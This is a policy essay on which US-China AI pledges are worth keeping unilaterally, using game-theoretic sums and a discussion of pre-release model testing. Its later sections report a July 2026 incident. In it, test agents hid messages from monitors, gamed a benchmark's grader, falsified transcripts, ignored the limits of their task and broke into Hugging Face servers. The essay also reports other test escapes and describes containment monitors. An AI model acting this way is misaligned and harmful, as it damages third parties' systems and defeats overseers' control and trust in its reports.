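# AI pledges between the United States and China that are worth keeping even if the other side cheats

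## What Washington and Beijing have promised each other on AI

A stand-alone pledge is a promise between states that leaves the state keeping it no worse off, even if the other state breaks it. Suppose two neighbours promise each other to fit smoke alarms. If one never does, the other has lost nothing by keeping his promise, because his own alarm still wakes him. If they had instead promised to give up their guard dogs and only one did, he would be an easier target for burglars than his neighbour. A promise like this is a conditional pledge, which is worth keeping only if the other side is likely enough to keep it too.

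The distinction matters for the United States and China because neither can look inside the other's AI laboratories, and neither much trusts the other's word. According to an essay in the online magazine China-US Focus, a formal AI treaty is unlikely any time soon, and even parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. Old grievances add to the distrust. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Washington now believes China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity talks with Beijing led to deals that put American companies at a disadvantage. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

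Pledges worth keeping even if the other side cheats might survive distrust between the two countries, since neither has to check on its rival before keeping them. The usual candidates are testing one's own models for dangerous abilities, warning the other side of AI incidents, answering a crisis line, and refusing to help terrorists or criminals make biological weapons. One Chinese scholar, whose remarks the newsletter aisafetychina summarised in 2026, called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended narrow areas where both clearly share a risk. The two governments have made only a few promises to each other so far, and many of these are agreements to talk.

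### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised their officials to begin talks on AI. The delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Foreign Ministry department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science and industry ministries, internet regulator and other technical agencies took part only in a supporting role, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs. It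 argues that Beijing treated the talks much as it had treated earlier climate talks, as a way to support the wider relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

The two sides also came to discuss different things. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China. Daniel Remler, a participant the paper quotes by name, was on the American side, so this account may be partial. The Chinese government described the meeting as in-depth, professional and constructive, and used it to argue that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither account mentions a promise. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial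 Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the meeting's results modest.

In August 2024 a Chinese press release on talks between Sullivan and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not happen. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to resume the dialogue and found little interest. The Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped run it both lapsed with the change of administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, written in September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had held no official talks on AI since Geneva, more than two years earlier.

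At Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times paraphrases this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the leaders did not go that far. Command and control includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. A state could put AI into these and still keep the Lima promise, so long as a person decides whether to launch. The Asia Society paper, written before the next official round, called the promise the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

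### Beijing, May 2026

The Los Angeles Times reported that the Trump administration changed its mind because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Shortly before Trump's state visit to Beijing, a senior US official said the White House wanted an AI communication channel like those it has with China in other sensitive fields, but that its form and how formal it would be were undecided.

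On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed at the summit to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention an agenda, a date or a channel.

Washington and Beijing seemed to share a worry about misuse of AI by non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs, which South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) singled out. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the American side in the talks. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, which appeared after the September summit, he said that future discussions could cover protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and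 to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Neither government has published such a protocol, and the Chinese official texts of 2026 do not mention one.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

By July, reporters had heard that a first round of talks was planned for September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, relaying Reuters, quoted the consultant Paul Triolo, who expected no large results and thought the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model.

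The round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

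This arrangement fixes one problem with the Geneva talks, because Bessent and He already deal with each other as counterparts. It also ties the AI talks to the success of a trade truce that expires in January 2027.

Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism that included an emergency line for AI safety incidents. When a *New York Times* reporter asked about this on 24 September, Guo declined to confirm it. He pointed to what China had already published and suggested asking the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026).

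The two governments confirmed their AI pledges at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, when each issued its own list of outcomes. The White House published its list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times reproduced the sentences on AI in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A day later, Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight items.

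| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Who staffs the channel | Nothing | Nothing |
| What counts as an incident | Nothing | Nothing |
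| What follows a message | Nothing | Nothing |

The difference in names is the most visible and probably the least important. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and few people claim that one exists yet. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House also stated that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. When asked about this, the Foreign Ministry politely replied that it "respects the US side's wording". NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reported that reply alongside Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the name. An "SI incident" in the American text is therefore most naturally read as an AI incident, and the word "super" does not by itself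 mean that an incident must be more serious before the channel can be used.

The last three rows matter more for judging the channel as a pledge. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the line or what information each side would have to share. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would have to be reported, or what either side should do after an alert.

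Bessent had filled in some of the details on his own. He described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, and he expected the next round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary listed neither. In these texts, the two governments promise to have a channel, but not to send anything through it or to respond when the other side does.

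The Chinese text adds, outside the numbered list, that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI, though a military line could well carry messages about an AI malfunction that looked like an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The United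 States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

Bessent described the meeting's most specific promise in a CNBC interview the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xi's remark about human control, as reported by the Global Times, is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention the military.

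Without a text, the content of the understanding depends on which of Bessent's phrases one uses. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes three versions. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These rules differ in scope. A drone that picks its own target during an offensive ordered by a general would break the first but arguably keep the third. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a commander weighs each strike or that an officer approves a plan in the morning. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, but whether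 an army could keep it without putting itself at a disadvantage depends on which version applies.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further and reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article does not specify the guardrails, and the phrase does not appear in Bessent's quoted remarks or the Global Times account, so the reported agreement is too thin to count as a promise.

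The Shenzhen meeting was separate from the round of the AI dialogue that both governments had announced for November, although The Korea Times had guessed in September that they might be the same. As late as 17 November the governments had given no date for the round. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN then reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed 27 November, that preparations were going ahead under the trade mechanism, and that officials had held several exchanges over the agenda and participants. No account or result of the session has come to light, so the round is best treated as scheduled but not confirmed to have taken place.

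### Written, reported and binding

The form of these promises matters as much as their subject to anyone weighing a new proposal. Three have a written basis on both sides: the Lima sentence on nuclear use, the dialogue, and the incident channel. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions rests on one American official's remarks on television. The protocols on non-state actors and the checks before release are topics the same official has said he would like to discuss.

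None of the publicly known promises is legally binding. They appear in summit readouts and press statements, with no signed agreement, inspections or penalties, so either government could drop its promise without breaking a treaty. This matters less for a stand-alone pledge than for a conditional one, because a state that would keep its promise anyway has less need of a way to enforce its rival's. But of the four usual candidates, only the crisis line appears in a text that both governments published, and they have promised only to set one up. On the other three, warnings, testing and biological weapons, negotiators would start from Bessent's spoken agenda.

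## How to tell whether a pledge is worth keeping alone

Suppose a negotiator turns one of Bessent's ideas into a written proposal, and Washington has to decide whether to accept it. China may break the promise while the United States keeps it. To find out how much that would matter, an official can estimate three quantities:

1. *b* is the benefit the United States gets from complying, whatever China does.
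2. *c* is what complying costs it in money, delay and the information it reveals.
3. *g* is what a cheating China gains because the United States complied, measured by how much that gain hurts the United States.

The sum is then:

Loss if cheated on = c + g − b

A U.S. official can estimate how much worse off the United States would be if it complied and China cheated than if neither country complied. If the United States would be no worse off, the pledge is worth keeping even if China cheats. Otherwise, its value depends on whether China complies, so the official also has to estimate how likely that is. Beijing can make the same comparison using its own estimates.

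For the two neighbours and their smoke alarms, g is zero, because a neighbour who goes without an alarm gains nothing when the other keeps the pledge. For the guard dogs, g accounts for most of the loss.

A state can have selfish reasons for a high b. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could show rivals that it is holding back on powerful AI, argues that doing so would benefit the United States itself by lowering the risk of an extremely damaging war with a rival trying to stop it from pulling ahead. This benefit depends on how the rival reacts, but it belongs in b because it does not require the rival to hold back too.

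### Testing models and capping computing power

The next two examples use invented points, which have no unit and only show how the sum works.

Suppose the two governments promise to make their companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release. The US government sets b at 5, because the tests might catch a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. It sets c at 2 for the testers and the delay, and g at 1 because Chinese companies that skip the tests could release their models a little sooner. The loss is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2. Even if China cheats, the United States is 2 points better off than if neither country tested, so it should keep the pledge.

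Now suppose the two countries promise to limit the computing power a company may use to train a model. Washington puts b at 3, for the money saved and the lower risk of losing control of an American system. It puts c at 4, because American models will be weaker, and g at 10, because China could take the lead if it ignored the cap. The loss is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

The cap might still be a good idea, since it could be worth a great deal if both countries kept it. Judging that takes two more estimates. Let r be the extra benefit to the United States if both comply, and say it is 15. Let t be what the United States would gain by cheating a China that kept its word, and say it is 6. If both keep the cap, the United States gets b − c + r, which is 14. If p is the chance that China keeps it, then:

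- by complying, the United States can expect 14p − 11(1 − p), or 25p − 11;
- by cheating, it can expect 6p.

Complying is worthwhile when 25p − 11 is at least 6p, so p must be at least 11/19, or about 58%. For any conditional pledge, this break-even probability is (c + g − b) / (r + g − t). If it is above 1, or if r + g − t is zero or less, no amount of trust makes complying worthwhile.

A state that knows nothing about its rival's intentions might treat keeping and cheating as equally likely, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the principle of indifference. Such a state should reject the cap, because a 50% chance that China complies is below the 58% needed to make the cap worthwhile. The chance may be lower still, because a government that does not expect to be caught has less reason to keep its word. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the American think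 tank R Street Institute published the week before the May 2026 summit, argues that an AI programme that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it. The testing pledge avoids this problem, since Washington would keep it even if it were sure that China would cheat.

### Harmony, stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

Game theorists set out choices like these in two-by-two tables. Each cell below gives the United States' points first and China's second, assuming both governments use the same figures. For testing, we assume that the United States gets nothing extra when China tests too (r = 0) and gains 1 point by skipping its tests while China runs them (t = 1).

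| Testing | China tests | China does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **US does not test** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If China tests, the United States gets 3 points by testing and 1 by not testing. If China does not test, the United States gets 2 by testing and 0 by not testing. Testing is better either way. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) calls this harmony, and gives the example of a believer in free trade who thinks his country should keep its markets open even if others close theirs. A government in this position needs to know only its own payoffs, not what its rival wants or will do.

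The cap on computing power gives a different table:

| Cap, t = 6 | China keeps the cap | China breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the cap** | 14, 14 | −11, 6 |
| **US breaks the cap** | 6, −11 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may be tempted to chase a hare. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the story to explain how states that want the same thing can fail to get it. Both countries like the joint cap best, so neither would cheat if it trusted the other to comply. But each would rather break the cap than be the only one keeping it.

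In the original stag hunt story, a man who chases a hare does equally well whatever the others do, but here a cheater gets 6 points if the other side keeps its pledge and 0 if it doesn't. Brian Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt* allows for this kind of difference, because a hare hunter may do better when his companion hunts the stag and there is less competition for the hares.

If cheating brought a larger gain, the same cap would become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a secret programme could give either country a lasting military lead, so that t is 20 instead of 6.

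| Cap, t = 20 | China keeps the cap | China breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the cap** | 14, 14 | −11, 20 |
| **US breaks the cap** | 20, −11 | 0, 0 |

The United States now does better by cheating whether China keeps the pledge (20 rather than 14) or cheats (0 rather than −11), and the same is true of China. Both therefore cheat and get 0, although each would get 14 if both kept the pledge. Trust does not help, because the break-even chance that the other side keeps its pledge is 220%, which is impossible.

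Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950, and Flood published the results in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford, and the name first appeared in print in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). If two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly, each can answer cheating with cheating, and cooperation becomes possible. But Oye stresses that they must be able to tell when the other side has cheated. Washington and Beijing would struggle to do that with a cap on computing power.

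Even if a pledge passes the test for loss, a state can still be tempted to break it. Suppose China published all its testing methods and results, so that American companies could save money by reading them instead of running their own tests, and t for testing rose from 1 to 4. If China tested, the United States would get 4 points by skipping its tests and only 3 by running them. If China did not test, the United States would still do better to test, so the pledge would still be worth keeping alone. But each government might wait for the other to do the work, a situation game theorists call chicken. An official should therefore also check that b − c + r is at least as large as t.

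The subject of a pledge does not determine which game it is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which sorts AI risks by type of game, classifies races for new capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Testing is a safe practice, but with the invented figures above the game is harmony, because the United States benefits enough from its own tests to cover their cost. A larger g would make it a stag hunt.

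Leaving out a cost can also change the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each player gets 2 points for the round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. If only these points counted, the game would be a deadlock, in which the players have nothing to gain from an agreement. But unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. If that risk can rise above about 13%, both players do better over the whole race when both are safe.

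### Mistakes that make a pledge look free

A pledge should be compared with what both countries would do without it for as long as it lasts. A common mistake is to compare it with what they are doing on the day they sign. A cap set just above the largest training run so far would not restrict American companies this month. But if they would have passed it within a year, c has to include the models they could not build. According to the R Street Institute, by the time Japan walked out of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, the countries that kept to its limits had planned their navies around them for years.

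The wrong baseline can also make a pledge look worse than it is. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border. The writer considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither country built one, so he could not see what an agreement might have saved.

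Officials may also forget what a pledge forces them to reveal. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety: advancing dangerous abilities in general, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets, and giving the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They note that research on how AI could be used to attack a country's own networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks. If the United States shared that knowledge, the lost secret would add to c and China's use of it would add to g. A promise to run tests at home and keep the results there avoids most of this, so an official should do the sum for the exact wording of a pledge.

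A delay of a few weeks matters more when the race is close. A country that is two years ahead can spend a month on tests without losing its lead, while one that is a month ahead cannot. In the model of a race towards superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the temptation to cut corners was strongest when the two countries were almost level. The gap can narrow, so a value of g that was right when the governments signed may be too low a year later.

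An official can also mistakenly count a benefit that depends on the rival's compliance. In the example of the cap, the 15 points of r come only if both countries comply. If an official added them to b, b would be 18 and the loss would be 4 + 10 − 18 = −4, so the cap would seem worth keeping alone. This mistake is likely when a danger crosses borders. If either country's system could escape control and harm everyone, a country that holds back alone removes only the part of the danger that comes from its own laboratories. To avoid the mistake, an official can imagine that China has already cheated and cross out every benefit that disappears.

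Finally, a pledge may change how the rival behaves in other ways. A crisis line, for instance, might lead a government to take more risks if it expects to talk its way out of trouble. Any harm from this belongs in g, since it results from the other side complying.

### What the sum is worth when the numbers are guesses

The result for testing depends on a narrow margin. If g rises from 1 to 4, perhaps because the race has tightened or because companies have to share their results, the loss becomes 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 and the testing pledge is no longer worth keeping alone. It would then be a stag hunt, and with r and t unchanged, the United States should still keep the pledge if it thought China was at least one-third likely to do the same.

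Jervis argued that a state that can withstand being cheated does not have to act out of fear of cheating, and can wait to see what the other side does. Because the loss here is small, Washington might start testing and reconsider after a year.

Nobody can measure these quantities, and more elaborate models have the same problem. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) modelled an AI agreement verified partly by special chips. They valued staying in the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5, and put the chance that a race would end in catastrophe at 10%. With these values, neither side would want to cheat if the first to cheat had less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead, that threshold falls to about 56%. They defend 1.5 as a reasonable balance between states that want to dominate and states that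 are mostly content with what they have, but warn that the result is very sensitive to it.

The two governments would also fill in the numbers differently, and so would people within each government. Jervis pointed out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, and that they differ in how much they will give up for security and how threatening they find a rival. American officials disagreed about g when they argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

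Some of the differences between Washington and Beijing would come from their positions in the race. Roussel and colleagues' model, which has not been peer reviewed, includes a "unilateral break threshold", the point at which a state sees the danger of losing control of AI as so great that it would pause even if its rival kept going. This is in effect the test for a stand-alone pledge, applied to a promise that demands far more of a state than testing does. The leading and trailing countries have different thresholds. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind speeds up because it sees a chance to overtake. A pledge that one government would keep regardless of its rival can therefore be one that the other would keep only if its rival did too.

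To decide whether a pledge stands alone, Washington only has to know whether complying alone is at least as good for it as neither side complying. It does not need exact figures for this, because, as Oye notes, the order of states' preferences is what matters in a game they play only once. The two governments also do not have to agree on the figures or use the same scale, since each compares only its own outcomes. Washington needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is only if complying alone is worse than neither side complying and it has to work out how much trust is enough.

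An official can also check which verdicts would hold if the estimates were wrong. Suppose each estimate of b, c and g could be off by up to a point in either direction. The loss on the cap would then lie between 8 and 14, so the cap is clearly not a stand-alone pledge. The loss on testing would lie between −5 and 1, so the testing pledge probably stands alone, but a government should check the figures more closely before relying on that.

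The sum is also a better guide than the form of an agreement. The R Street Institute advised talking to China but signing nothing, since formal limits bind the honest side while a hotline limits nobody. That is good advice about the cap. But a government that follows an unwritten understanding to slow down has the same c and g as one that has signed a treaty, and signing a promise to test one's own models adds little to the cost of the tests. Officials who disagree about such a promise can use the sum to see which number they disagree about. If it is g, they could propose that each country keep its test results to itself, or limit how long the tests may delay a release.

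## Testing models for dangerous abilities before release

On the invented figures above, a promise to test one's own models is probably worth keeping even if the other side cheats. But those figures left out a risk of testing that became obvious in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

The nearest thing to an offer of testing so far came in a speech by Bessent shortly before the Shenzhen summit. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The governments could do this without requiring any company to run a test. A real testing pledge would need more detail, and its burden would depend heavily on the terms negotiators chose.

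### What the promise has to cover

Negotiators would first have to choose which dangers to test for. Brookings proposes a short list: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The US government's main testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looks mostly at cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, updated by a national standards committee in September 2025, lists the same three risks, along with nuclear misuse and loss of control. The two governments could therefore agree on a list fairly quickly.

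Writing the tests is harder. ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the July break-in, consists of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Tests like this are themselves sensitive. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it.

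Testers then have to decide whether to run the model with its safeguards on or off. Tests with the safeguards off show what the model could do for someone who got round them, while tests with them on show what an ordinary user will meet. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the infrastructure around them could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. A government could keep a vaguely worded pledge by testing only with the safeguards on, which can make a model look safer. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards, and nearly all of China's models are open.

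Keeping a reliable record is also harder than it sounds. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July case. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. An auditor who trusted those transcripts would have misread what the models did.

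Test results may not be made public. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about what happened in July. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. This secrecy does little harm to a stand-alone pledge, because neither side needs the other's results to benefit from its own.

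### Testing a model and acting on the result

A government can promise that its companies will test their models without promising what happens if a test finds a dangerous ability. A promise only to test costs much less, because testing takes staff, computers and some time, while a promise to withhold any model that fails puts the model's whole value at risk.

Under current American policy, CAISI can test models and make recommendations, but it cannot block a release. The executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that its testing provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord saying that companies should monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors and report to a committee of the board.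 National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and names no supervising agency. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" that companies "should" do these things, and that the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly.

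Governments can cause serious disruption when they act without a rule agreed beforehand. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, on 9 June. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to the model, fearing that adversaries and non-state actors could get around the safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew it from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable.

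Finding out that a model could help a criminal attack a hospital does almost no good unless someone acts on it. A pledge could therefore add a small step between testing a model and withholding it, requiring the company to give the results to a named official or senior manager who has the power to order a fix or a delay. The July case supports this step, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue.

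### The Hugging Face break-in

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The agents that attacked it were models that could run commands and use software tools by themselves. OpenAI tested them in sandboxes, isolated computers from which many of them were not supposed to reach the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

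The problem began in training, where OpenAI let agents reach Artifactory, a store of software packages on its own network, so that they could install software. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time.

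On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and decided they did not need to stop the run. By then the agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory. On 4 July the agents overloaded it and it went down. OpenAI removed the shared password the agents had used, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of the response had not understood that the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them in this period.

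On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198.

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without hacking anything. They had also read the published paper about the test and inferred that the grader would check how they had got the answer. Much of what they did next was meant to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, so the agents gained no points from any of this.

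Some agents searched Hugging Face for other people's ExploitGym runs to learn how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed in a public dataset. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to expose the passwords of Hugging Face's servers when they opened it. Another agent then found a way to run commands on those servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

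About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Some refused, citing ethical objections in their written reasoning. Others noted that they were probably outside the scope of their task but continued. One that had paused over this resumed when another agent posted "GO".

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when an alert led it to agents that had meanwhile taken control of one of its research clusters. It connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

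In early coverage, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most already had the answers and were looking for clues about the grader. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts but could remove confidential material from their report. They concentrated on the week of the attack and did not check OpenAI's account, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May and June.

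Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of the 44 did not involve a break-in.

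### What a test costs, and what it brings

The usual objection to testing is that it delays release. Under the June executive order, a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a longer window. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) acknowledged that some might disagree with the 30-day window, but called the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

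The available figures show only the scale of the staff and computing involved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and wrote a 91-page report to study one week of one incident. ExploitGym used tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Asia Society notes that CAISI has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train, which has strengthened the case for giving it more money. Running the tests probably costs little compared with training. An official preparing a pledge should still ask the companies for their bills, because OpenAI's published account of the incident does not include one.

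Containment is an easily overlooked part of testing. Testers learn most from a dangerous model when its safeguards are off, which is also when it is most likely to do harm, so they have to build the protection around the model instead. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is now isolating its sandboxes more strictly and cutting more of them off from the internet. It also runs a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning during every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If the monitor raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It made that estimate afterwards, having improved the monitor with the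 incident in mind, so the real margin might have been smaller.

OpenAI also moved staff to security work and paused part of its training, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in training models meant for release, and its largest planned training run did not resume until 28 August. These delays are more serious than a wait before release because they hold up the next model as well as the current one.

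On 16 October CAISI, which the administration had by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", published ten voluntary practices for such incidents with two other agencies. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them, companies should:

- let agents reach only approved network addresses;
- plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area;
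- attack their own controls before relying on them;
- decide in advance when to shut a test down;
- restart only when senior managers accept the risk.

A testing pledge without these safeguards would be easier to keep but possibly worse than no pledge, because it could lead inexperienced companies to run hacking tests without properly isolating them.

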